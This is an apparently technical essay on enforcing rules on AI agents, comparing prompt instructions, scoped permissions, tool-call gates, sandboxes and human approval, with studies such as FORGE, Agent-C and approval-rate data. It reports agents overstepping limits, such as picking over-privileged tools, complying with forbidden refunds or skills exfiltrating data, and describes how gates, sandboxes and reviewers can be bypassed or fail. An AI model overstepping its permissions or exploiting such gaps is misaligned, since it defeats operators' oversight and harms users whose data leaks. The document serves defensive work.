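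The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since all sides want checks outside the model for serious actions. OpenClaw and Baracaldo are right to count the model as a layer, because the checks have faults too. If a gate misses one forbidden call in 100, an agent that proposes ten such calls a year is much safer behind it than one that proposes 1,000. Reducing the number of forbidden calls the model proposes is worthwhile, as long as nobody treats that reduction as a limit on what the agent can do.

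For some rules, no better mechanism exists. A company may want its agent not to flatter the user, but no program can reliably distinguish flattery from deserved praise. Baracaldo notes that researchers are still working out what sycophancy is, and that no deterministic mechanism prevents it. The available methods, such as adjusting the model's internal activations while it runs, also work only some of the time. She accepts soft enforcement here as the best anyone can do, and points out that leaving the problem alone can lead to deaths when a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions. She objects when an operator relies on an instruction for a rule that a database permission could enforce, like the retailer's.

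### Which kind of control an instruction is

An instruction is a control in the broad sense, but it does not enforce compliance. Better training can change how often the model breaches the instruction, but it cannot make the instruction an enforcing control. If the objective is to keep breaches rare, whether the instruction passes the auditor's test depends on the results of trials.

The results of those trials would apply only to one combination of wording, model and harness. *SOCpilot* (2026) ran two models on 200 security incidents, with and without the same policy text in the prompt. The text slightly reduced violations by gpt-5.2 and sharply increased those by claude-sonnet-4-6. A retailer that has tested its four words on one model therefore needs to test them again before it switches to another. The results of Lee and colleagues suggest that it should also retest them before it adds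 a line telling the agent to keep going until the job is done.

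## Scoped permissions and other settings

Instructions work only through the model, but other software reads settings. The retailer's read-only token therefore blocks a deletion even if the model ignores the rule. Settings seem to remedy the weaknesses of instructions, though there is an argument that even careful configuration is not control.

### The argument and its answer

The argument starts from the premise that a setting only records a choice. The retailer's read-only permission is a row in one of the database's own tables, and an OpenClaw operator's choices are lines in a text file. An administrator can name the wrong table, a colleague can widen the permission next month, and a program can run without reading the file. A setting therefore constrains nothing by itself, so on this view it is not a control.

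The objection is that a definition that excludes whatever depends on configuration leaves hardly any technical controls, because operators configure every firewall and access system. Kaptein and colleagues give a simple counterexample, an agent that cannot send email because it lacks permission. They call this "genuine enforcement" because the missing permission removes every path that includes sending an email, whatever the model proposes.

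The two sides mean different things by "configuration". One means the recorded value alone, and the other means the value together with the mechanism that reads and applies it. The database, for example, blocks a deletion only when its permission check is on and the account's recorded value forbids deleting. The deletion succeeds if the administrator changes the account from "read" to "read and delete" while the check is on, or if the account stays at "read" but the check is off.

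The argument is right about the value alone, and the email example is right about the value and mechanism together. But the argument concludes that configuration is not control only by assuming that a control must work alone. The permission check doesn't work alone either, because it must be given the rule it applies. The fact that choices can be wrong or change shows only that an enforcing control can fail while all its software works as designed.

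An operator who reports that a permission is set has therefore not shown that it is an enforcing control. That also depends on which program reads the setting, what its value allows and who can change it. Settings fail in five main ways.

### Permissions broader than the task

A permission check can work correctly and still allow damage if the permissions it enforces are too broad. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to discover and call tools offered by a separate program, called an MCP server. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, describes a file tool that can read and write a user's whole home directory when it needs only one project folder, and a tool for summarising email that can also delete and send it.

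Excess permissions were a problem before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites two measurements from the kinds of systems that agents now work in. One vendor's analysis of cloud services found that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. The other measurement found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs that build and test code, had more privilege than they needed. According to the paper, the excess persists because its holders never use most of it.

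Agents may use more privilege than a task needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated tasks. Each had three tools with narrow privileges and three with broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The simulation made calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary faults unrelated to privilege, such as connection errors. An agent counted as over-privileged if it used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

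Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of cases, with Qwen3-8B highest at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. But GPT-5.2 turned to broad tools more often after repeated failures. It chose one immediately in five cases, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Real tools may not fail repeatedly like this, so the rates are not an estimate of ordinary behaviour. They do suggest that the retailer's agent could turn to an administrator's tool, if one is available, when it gets a timeout while deleting test orders.

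A follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), added each tool's privilege class and a cost rating from 1 to 10 to its description. This reduced premature use of broad tools on every model that had a measurable rate of it, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, raising the share of tasks completed without a broad tool by up to 32.4 percentage points. The labels are still only advice to the model. Removing the broad tools would prevent their premature use entirely, but the agent could then no longer do any task that needs them.

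Excess permissions are harder to measure in deployed software, because somebody has to decide what each task needs. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP applications from one marketplace. They found network functions in 1,438 of them (56%), functions that control processes or other parts of the system in 1,237 (48%), and file functions in 613 (24%). These counts don't measure excess, since some tools need sensitive functions, as a web-search tool needs the network. The excess arises because most of the applications run directly on the user's machine with little isolation, which usually lets a tool that needs one network address contact any other.

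Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, came closer to measuring excess itself. They studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to carry out a particular kind of job. In their definition, an action *a* is over-privileged for a request *p* if

*a* is of a sensitive type, and (*p* does not authorise *a*, or the agent can complete *p* without *a*).

Sensitive types of action include reading private data, sending data out and running commands. For each suspicious action, the software generated requests that would trigger it, then ran the skill in an isolated environment with and without the action. A model then judged whether the request had authorised the action and whether the run without the action still met the user's goal.

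Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, 6,590 (9.6%) took at least one over-privileged action. One was a skill for tracking work sessions. When a user asked for a chart of the last seven days, the skill also had the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect network settings and command history to send out.

The estimate looks fairly reliable. When people checked 300 of the flagged skills, they confirmed about 94% of them, after weighting. In a separate set of 200 skills labelled by people, the software missed five of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged six of the 100 harmless ones. The two checks are hard to reconcile, because a 6% false-alarm rate across the marketplaces would produce about 3,700 false alarms, while the first check implies fewer than 400. The labelled set may contain more borderline cases. The study counts only what skills do, so it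 leaves out permissions that a skill has but never uses.

Asking users to choose narrower permissions may not help much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. The policies they wrote blocked less overreach than either an automatic mode or prompts that asked for permission while the agent worked. The policies led to fewer prompts but did not reliably save time. According to the study, agents can discover new tools while they run, and a tool's name may not make its consequences clear. An operator with specialist staff might do better, but the study did not test that.

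### Another route to the same resource

A setting can correctly restrict one tool while another tool or credential still gives the agent access to the same resource. OpenClaw's audit command inspects an installation for known faults, and its *Security audit checks* lists what the command can report. The command warns when the operator has turned off the tools that write and edit files but left shell commands available without a sandbox that limits file access. The agent can then still change files through the shell.

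Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measured how much such settings change what an agent can bring about. They listed 599 outcomes that require authority, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of credentials. For 13 configurations of three coding agents, they worked out who would have to take part in each outcome, whether the agent, the user or a reviewing model. Two numbers summarise a configuration:

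- System authority is the share of the 599 outcomes that the participants can bring about at all.
- Authority separation is the smallest number of participants who must act together to bring about an outcome, averaged over the outcomes that are possible.

OpenCode and Gemini CLI both have a mode called Plan, which suggests that the agent will plan changes without making them. In Gemini CLI, switching to Plan cut the possible outcomes from 552 to 76. In OpenCode, the agent could bring about the same 537 outcomes without the user's participation in Plan as in the ordinary Build mode, because Plan restricts one way of editing files and leaves other routes open.

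The results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, show a different gap between a setting's name and its effect. Its Full Access mode makes all 599 outcomes possible, but the mode that asks the user for approval already makes 597 possible. The difference is in who has to agree. With approvals on, the agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and needs the user for 279, so authority separation is

(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 ≈ 1.47.

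In Full Access, it is exactly 1. The agent and user can therefore still do almost everything together when the agent has to ask for approval, and the protection this gives depends on how carefully the user answers.

These measures count every outcome equally, so they can hide the one that matters most to a particular operator. They also show which outcomes are possible, but not how often they happen. But the method suits the retailer well, which can start with the outcome, a row missing from the production orders, and list every tool and credential that could cause it, instead of checking each tool's settings in turn.

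The other route can also be a program acting for someone else. People who lack a permission can sometimes reach a resource through a program that has it, a problem known as the confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which gave the problem its name, describes events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain what went wrong. The compiler recorded each user's computing time in a billing file, so it could write to that file, but ordinary users could not. When a user named the billing file for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing data.

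The permission check worked correctly. The compiler had authority from one source to write to the user's files and from another to write to the billing file. It used its billing authority to carry out a request that only its authority over the user's files should have covered. Narrowing its permissions would not have helped, because it needed both to do its job.

An agent with its own credential is in the same position. The retailer's customers cannot read each other's addresses, but the agent can, so a customer may try to get addresses by asking the agent or leaving instructions in an order comment. Keeping conversations apart does not solve this. In OpenClaw, the identifier that separates people's sessions only routes messages, and OpenClaw warns operators not to mistake it for authorisation.

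Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, looked for a form of this problem in 6,137 MCP servers. They found that 2,846 (46.4%) either did not check authorisation or obtained it once and reused it without checking who was calling. An agent that connects later can then use the approval a user gave to an earlier one.

This figure measures missing checks, not excess permissions or successful attacks, and a missing check does little harm if nobody else can reach the server. Huang and colleagues separately reviewed 87 widely used MCP projects and found that eight (about 9%) had authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands remotely. That percentage is probably a better guide to the immediate danger in popular software.

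Hardy's subtitle, "or why capabilities might have been invented", suggests a remedy. A capability is a reference to a particular object that also carries permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for the output file, and had none for the billing file. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a harness that calls the database with the permissions of the person making the request. This would stop a customer from getting someone else's address by asking the agent directly. It would protect less against instructions in an order comment that the agent reads while working for an engineer, because the harness would then use the engineer's permissions.

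### Harmless steps that combine into a breach

Suppose the retailer's agent reads the customer database to answer questions and sends email to tell customers about deliveries. It needs both permissions. If it reads 1,000 addresses and emails them to a stranger, it has used only permissions it was supposed to have. Kaptein and colleagues use the same pair of actions to show the limits of access control. Each action is harmless by itself, but reading the database and then sending an email may leak data, and inspecting either step alone would not reveal the leak.

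Most access systems decide each request regardless of what the agent did before. If each permission is either on or off, the retailer has four combinations. Three of them prevent the leak, but each also stops the agent from doing part of its job.

Finer settings help to some extent. The retailer could limit the email tool to the address on the order, which would stop the agent from sending a customer list to a stranger. It could also divide the work between two agents. OpenClaw recommends using a separate agent with no tools, or only read-only ones, to summarise untrusted material and pass the summary to the main agent. This keeps the original text away from the more powerful tools, although the summary can still carry some of the attacker's instructions.

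Permitted actions can also combine to break a rule when the work is divided between agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential information from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its permissions, but together they may break the bank's rule. Enforcing a rule about sequences requires a check that takes earlier actions into account.

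The number of combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and an operator who approves tools one at a time reviews none of those pairs. *MCP-38* notes that someone who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools, so adding a harmless tool can make an existing one more dangerous.

### Settings that are not in force

A configuration can contain a restriction that no running software applies. OpenClaw's audit checks for several such faults and for mismatches that block more than the operator intended. The table gives five examples from OpenClaw's catalogue and the related documentation.

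| What the operator has set | What happens |
|---|---|
| Options for a Docker sandbox, with sandbox mode off | The options have no effect |
| A "minimal" tool profile for all agents, and a different profile for one agent | That agent's own profile overrides the minimal one |
| A pattern or a piece of shell text in the list of denied commands for a connected device | The entry blocks nothing, because OpenClaw compares only exact command names |
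| Shell commands directed to the sandbox, with sandbox mode off | OpenClaw refuses to run the commands |
| A sender's changeable display name on the list of permitted senders, with name matching off | The entry admits nobody |

The sandbox options are the clearest case. An operator may have set the container's network and the folders it can reach, but whether those settings apply depends on a different one, the sandbox mode. A colleague who reads only those lines would see a detailed description of a sandbox that may not be in use.

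The software is working as designed when a specific setting overrides the general profile. The design is reasonable, because a company may want one agent to have more tools than the rest. But anyone who checks only the general setting will wrongly believe that its limit applies to every agent.

When the sandbox is missing, OpenClaw refuses to run commands if the operator explicitly chose the sandbox for them, and the operator soon notices. If the operator left the choice on automatic, OpenClaw runs the commands on the host computer, and everything seems to work. Refusing, which security engineers call failing closed, is safer here because the fault stops the agent's work instead of removing its limits.

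The audit's catalogue is evidence that these faults can occur and that the maintainers consider them worth checking for, but it gives no figures on how common they are. An ordinary audit reads the configuration and file permissions but does not attempt a forbidden action, so a clean result means only that it found none of the faults it looks for. Its automatic repair tightens file permissions and some group chat rules, but according to OpenClaw, it does not disable tools or change network exposure. The operator also has to correct the sandbox mode and the overridden profile by hand.

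### Settings that the agent or a later change can alter

A correct setting may not stay correct, and the agent itself can change it if it can write to where the setting is stored. OpenClaw's audit gives its highest severity rating to a configuration file that other users or processes can modify, because they could change which tools the agent may use.

In May 2026, OpenClaw's model could still edit the configuration with a tool that accepted changes only to a short list of settings for prompts, the choice of model and when to respond to mentions. OpenClaw explained that any sensitive setting added later would be protected unless the maintainers deliberately put it on the list. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, but the list restricted only that tool, not other ways of changing the configuration file.

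An operator can suppress an audit finding after deciding to accept the risk, and the audit then adds a notice that its output may be incomplete. According to OpenClaw, an agent needs approval to change these suppressions through a shell command, unless shell commands run with full access and no prompts. The default installation runs them that way, so the approval requirement protects only operators who have tightened the default.

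Changes made by people and software updates are less dramatic and may be more common. *MCP-38* describes how permissions accumulate because each new MCP server feature adds more access and nobody removes it when the feature is retired. The retailer's agent might get write access to the production orders for a one-week migration and keep it for years.

An update can change the effect of a setting that nobody has touched. OpenClaw's guide from May 2026 warned operators not to assume that shell commands with no stated destination would go to the sandbox. The default had become "auto", which uses the host computer when the sandbox is off. An operator who had relied on the old default could find no difference between the configuration files from before and after the update. A harmless test command that reports where it ran would have revealed the change.

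## Checks outside the model before an action runs

Suppose the retailer wants its agent to cancel customers' orders, but only before they ship. An ordinary database permission cannot express that condition, because it either lets the agent change the orders table or doesn't. An instruction can state the condition but cannot enforce it. A gate can enforce it, because it examines each tool call before the call runs and can look up whether the order has shipped. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes fixed rules outside the model as the dominant pattern of defence for agents, and AWS sells a gateway that checks whether each tool call is authorised.

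### How a gate handles one tool call

A customer writes that order 4417 hasn't shipped yet and asks for a cancellation. The model proposes a call to the cancellation tool with that order number. A gate then works in four steps:

1. It intercepts the call. The harness passes the call to the gate instead of the tool. The gate can be part of the harness or a separate program between the agent and an MCP server, as in the prototype built for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*
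2. It reads trusted state. Here it looks up order 4417 in the shipping records. It ignores the customer's statement and anything the model has written about the order.
3. It evaluates the rule. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}. No model takes part, so the same call and the same records always give the same answer.
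4. It acts on the answer. If the order has not shipped, the harness runs the tool. If it has, the tool never receives the call, and the model gets the reason as text so that it can try something else. Some gates have a third outcome, which is to hold the call until a person decides.

A gate that reads trusted state is hard to manipulate through conversation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated shop whose system prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply. The paper's software, Agent-C, compares the payment method in the proposed refund with the one on the order, so the customer's insistence makes no difference. It also checks the sequence of calls. For example, it blocks the agent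 from opening an order until the agent has identified the customer and the records show that the order is theirs.

Agent-C raised compliance with the shop's and an airline's rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models completed slightly more tasks. Compliance is 100% by design because the software blocks any call that breaks the rules as written, so the result isn't evidence that the rules are right.

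Trusted records can also be wrong. *Agenra* (2026) gives the example of a compromised directory that returns a false address. The gate follows its lookup rule, but the message still goes to the wrong place.

The checks take little time. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, measured a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds in their own prototype, which compares proposed changes to cloud infrastructure with the system's real state.

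### Default deny, failing open and failing closed

Under default deny, a gate refuses any call that none of its rules mention. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults to tool calls. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, and Dogwood, the policy language in *Tether* (2026), both work this way, so an operator who uses either has to write a rule permitting each kind of action the agent needs. In guidance reported by Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson call default deny for tool calls the most critical architectural pattern in agent security.

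A gate can also fail because its program crashes or the shipping database doesn't respond. A gate that fails open then lets the call run, while one that fails closed refuses it. Default deny doesn't guarantee that a gate fails closed, because a gate that has crashed may never reach its default.

The gates that Reddy and colleagues built fail open, meaning they let an action run if the gate itself breaks, so that faults in the gates' code could not add mistaken refusals. This is sensible in an experiment with simulated bookings. At the retailer, an outage of the shipping database would let the agent cancel orders that had already shipped, perhaps leaving only a line in an error log. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a gate that fails closed and rejects any tool it does not recognise. The prototype in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*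 prompts the user when a rule is missing or when it fails to classify the tool.

An operator can make this choice separately for each tool, because the consequences differ. Customers have to wait if the agent cannot look up delivery dates for ten minutes, but the retailer has to recover parcels if the agent spends ten minutes cancelling shipped orders.

### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

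A gate that runs in the same process as the agent's code shares that code's memory, files and privileges. In OpenClaw, for instance, a faulty or malicious plugin could alter a gate running in the same Gateway process. Running the gate as a separate program under another account removes this risk and meets much of the requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof.

According to *Agenra*, the agent may request an action but must not be able to change the policy or issue approvals, and the operator has to protect both the gate and the path from the gate to the tool. The path matters because the agent can bypass even a perfect gate if the database accepts the same call from somewhere else. One remedy is to give the database credential to the gate and not to the agent.

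How much separation a gate needs from the agent depends on what the agent can do. Reddy and colleagues ran their gates inside the benchmark's program, which was safe enough because the model had only an airline's booking tools and no access to the code. An agent with a shell might edit a gate running there.

### Sandboxes beside gates

A sandbox works even when nobody can tell from a command what it will do, because it does not judge individual commands. A gate on a cancellation tool receives an order number in a labelled field, but a gate on a shell receives only a line of text. *Tether* states a rule exactly for tools with labelled fields but can only approximate it for a shell. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The retailer's sandbox would still keep that code away from the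 production database.

A sandbox does not protect resources that the agent needs for its task. To cancel unshipped orders, the agent needs access to the order database, and a sandbox that allows this access also exposes the shipped orders. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because an operator has to configure each new capability and any task that needs network or host access breaks the isolation.

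Sandboxing and user approval work well together. OpenAI's Codex, for example, runs operations inside its sandbox without asking and interrupts the user for approval only when an operation would cross the sandbox boundary, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

### The airline-booking experiment

Reddy and colleagues tested gates on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service jobs. The agent books, changes and cancels flights through tools. Its prompt contains the airline's policy, but the tools do not fully enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool can cancel a reservation even when the policy forbids it.

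The main agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and another model played the customer. Each of the 50 tasks ran five times without gates and five times with them. A run succeeded if the benchmark's evaluator accepted the final state of the database.

Without gates, the agent succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%). In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong but no tool had returned an error, so the transcript would have looked normal to anyone reading it.

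Four gates read the database before each change and refused calls that broke a particular rule. To check the gates, Reddy and colleagues compared refusals from several runs with a reference solution for each task. They counted a refusal as correct if the reference solution did not make the change either.

| Gate | What it refuses | Refusals checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a reservation that is ineligible because of its fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken | 161 | 161 (100%) |
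| Read before write | Changing a record the agent has not read in this session | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against the policy | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

With all four gates, success rose to 42.0%. In a replication with new random seeds and 15 runs per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8%.

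Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. This is good evidence that the gates caused the improvement.

Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate, the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. It was especially useful in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates solved this task in all 16 runs, while those without them solved it at most once in 16. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 refusals. Because it is deterministic, it will repeat the same mistake whenever the same situation arises.

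A correct refusal may not lead to a finished task. All nine of the passenger gate's refusals were correct, yet removing the gate did not reduce task success. In one task, the agent was repeatedly refused, never found a permitted solution, and failed all five runs.

A gate helps when a tool would otherwise carry out a forbidden call, and gates added little in two comparisons where the tools already rejected many bad calls. In the retail part of τ²-bench, where tools enforce many of their own rules, success went from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them. The difference is within chance, and Reddy and colleagues attribute it largely to a bug in their gates. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling where bad calls usually return errors, their gate refused no calls in 200 tasks.

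The experiment has several weaknesses. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on 50 tasks, and the replication used the same tasks with different seeds. Each refusal gave the agent a reason, and that reason may have helped as much as the block itself. They also did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well.

The result for a newer model, gpt-5.2, is less certain. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated the test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The gates refused at least one call in 43 of 250 runs, which shows that the newer model still attempted forbidden changes.

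### Rules that block the wrong calls

Other gates have had problems like the baggage gate's. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a model to turn the benchmark's airline and retail policies into gate rules. The model turned a clause about authenticating the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that identify customers, so no conversation could continue. Another rule would have required the customer's confirmation just to check a flight's status.

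The software compares each proposed rule with the specifications of the tools, and it repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. With a small open model as the agent, the remaining rules cut the share of database changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks. The number of changes that followed the policy fell only from 119 to 113, so nearly all the calls the rules blocked were ones that would have broken the policy.

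In the retail tasks, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The retail tools evidently enforce only part of their policy, and a gate can still prevent breaches there even if it does not raise task success, as it did not in the experiment by Reddy and colleagues.

### FORGE and the history of an action

A gate that checks only the current call and current records would miss the leak described earlier, in which the agent reads customers' addresses and then emails them to a stranger. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate called FORGE that also checks what led up to each action.

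FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. For example, it links an email the model writes to everything that was in the model's input at the time. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE follows these links backwards and checks what it finds against the operator's policy.

The operator writes the policy in Datalog, a language in which each rule gives a conclusion, then the conditions for it. This rule refuses action *a* if it sends something outside the organisation, untrusted material has influenced it, and it carries sensitive data:

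`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

A second rule spreads the "tainted" label along the links, so that an event is tainted if anything it depends on is tainted:

`Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).`

If the retailer's agent reads an outsider's order comment, then a customer list, and then tries to email an outside address, the email has both labels and FORGE blocks it. A refusal overrides a permission, and if no rule applies, FORGE uses the operator's default.

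Datalog treats any fact that it cannot find or derive as false, so the effect of a missing fact depends on how the rule is written. If nobody has marked the customer list as sensitive, the rule above does not apply, and the email goes out unless the default is to refuse. A rule that requires an approval on record, by contrast, blocks the call if the approval is missing.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE in four settings. The table gives the results without FORGE, then with it. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, both versions of the agent also had a simple defence that repeats the user's request.

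| Test | Breaches or successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed | Mean seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and email agent, 5 trials | 5 of 5; then 0 of 5 | 5 of 5; then 5 of 5 | 5.3; then 7.6 to 11.1, depending on the policy |
| Drug-safety research agents, 15 trials | 40 unauthorised queries; then 0 | 15 of 15; then 15 of 15 | 59.4; then 67.3 |
| AgentDojo | 14.1%; then 0.9% | 83.7%; then 62.5% | 5.9; then 7.7 |
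| τ²-bench airline, three models | – | 74.7%; then 81.5% | 67.1; then 70.7 |
| τ²-bench retail, three models | – | 86.3%; then 87.4% | 63.8; then 63.6 |

The airline and retail results agree with those of Reddy and colleagues in that the gain is clear where the tools are permissive and small where they are not. They also strengthen the evidence that gates help newer models. In airline tasks with different gates and a different simulated customer, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.5% to 86.0%, though Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview slipped from 82.5% to 81.0%.

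Yu and colleagues cite a far larger gain for FORGE, from 58% to 98%, but on six selected tasks. Selection had the same effect in Reddy and colleagues' own data, where the gain was 30 points instead of 12 on eight tasks with many forbidden changes.

On AgentDojo, FORGE stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent finished about a quarter fewer tasks. Under a stricter policy, which refuses any consequential action that untrusted content may have influenced, the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. Agents often have to act on what they read, such as an invoice that gives the amount to pay, so a rule against acting on untrusted material also blocks much of their legitimate work.

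Deciding whether to allow an action took a median of less than one millisecond in the airline tests. Some of the extra running time comes from the agent retrying after a refusal. In the drug-safety test, the average cost of a run rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through its check and the facts it records are accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover channels that nobody has connected to FORGE. In the AgentDojo test, for instance, FORGE did not check the agent's final written answer, and the attacks that still took effect worked through that answer. The policy also has to match what the operator intends. FORGE can use a model to translate ordinary language into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that this translation carries no guarantee and that people have to validate it.

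### When the gate asks a person

Some rules depend on facts that no database contains, such as whether the engineer meant last month's orders. In those cases, a gate can hold the call and ask a person. This is enforcement because the call doesn't run until someone answers, but it may not prevent a mistake if that person answers without reading the request.

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

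In a more telling controlled study, which Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. But neither point explains why refusals became rarer as the prompts accumulated.

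An independent study gives a better picture of human judgement. The 113 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of these overreaching actions. The approval rate was 46% when a model handled some of the harmless actions first, and 67% for requests triggered by the participant's own "ask" rule.

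People in this study refused 60% of the improper actions, compared with 14% in Anthropic's, even though many of the actions were mild, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. They probably refused more often partly because they saw at most 18 requests, more than a third of those were improper, and each request described the action in plain words with the recipient or amount. Coding agents, by contrast, can show developers long runs of technical commands, nearly all of them harmless.

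Approval is a formality if the user would give the same answer to any request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found problems with user review in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that such a record may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working.

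Asking users for approval less often, and about things they can judge, should help. Most of the 15 commercial systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ask users to approve single commands or calls, but a few ask them to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, according to Anthropic. Some of the plan rejections will be matters of taste, but the higher rate suggests that people read the plans.

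Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second model. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study of paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17%, usually because it mistook something the user had said for consent. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls.

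Such a check stops any action it flags, whether or not the agent cooperates, but it is not guaranteed to flag a particular action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the run if it is unattended.

The retailer can use the shipping rule to settle most cancellations without asking a person. People can then review the few actions that no rule can settle. Rittenhouse and Johnson would also have a person review every high-impact action, however confident the system is. The approval request should name the customer, the order and the amount, because a person who sees only a database command has little basis for rejecting it.

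## Which rules can be enforced

A gate decides whether to allow a tool call before the call runs, when it can check what the agent has done but not what it will do next. It can enforce a rule such as "never cancel a shipped order", but not "always send the customer a confirmation after a refund", because no single call breaks the second rule and the gate has nothing to refuse. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce.

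### Safety properties

Reference monitors, firewalls and most of the protection in operating systems watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider proved that any mechanism that works this way can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, meaning that every breach happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can undo it. "Safety" here does not refer to how dangerous the action is.

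More exactly, a rule P is the set of runs it permits, where a run is a finite or endless sequence of actions. P is a safety property if, for every run x outside P,

there is a number n such that the first n actions of x, followed by anything at all, are still outside P.

A monitor has to stop a forbidden run at some step, with no information about how the run would have continued. If a later action could have made the run comply with the rule, the monitor may have stopped a run that the rule permits.

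One of Schneider's examples is a program that must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read, after which it accepts any step except sending. Access control is also a safety property, and Basin et al. (2012) note that access rules that depend on earlier events are too.

Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the monitor's definition of "send" has to include them all. An agent, for example, can also send by running a shell command that uploads a file.

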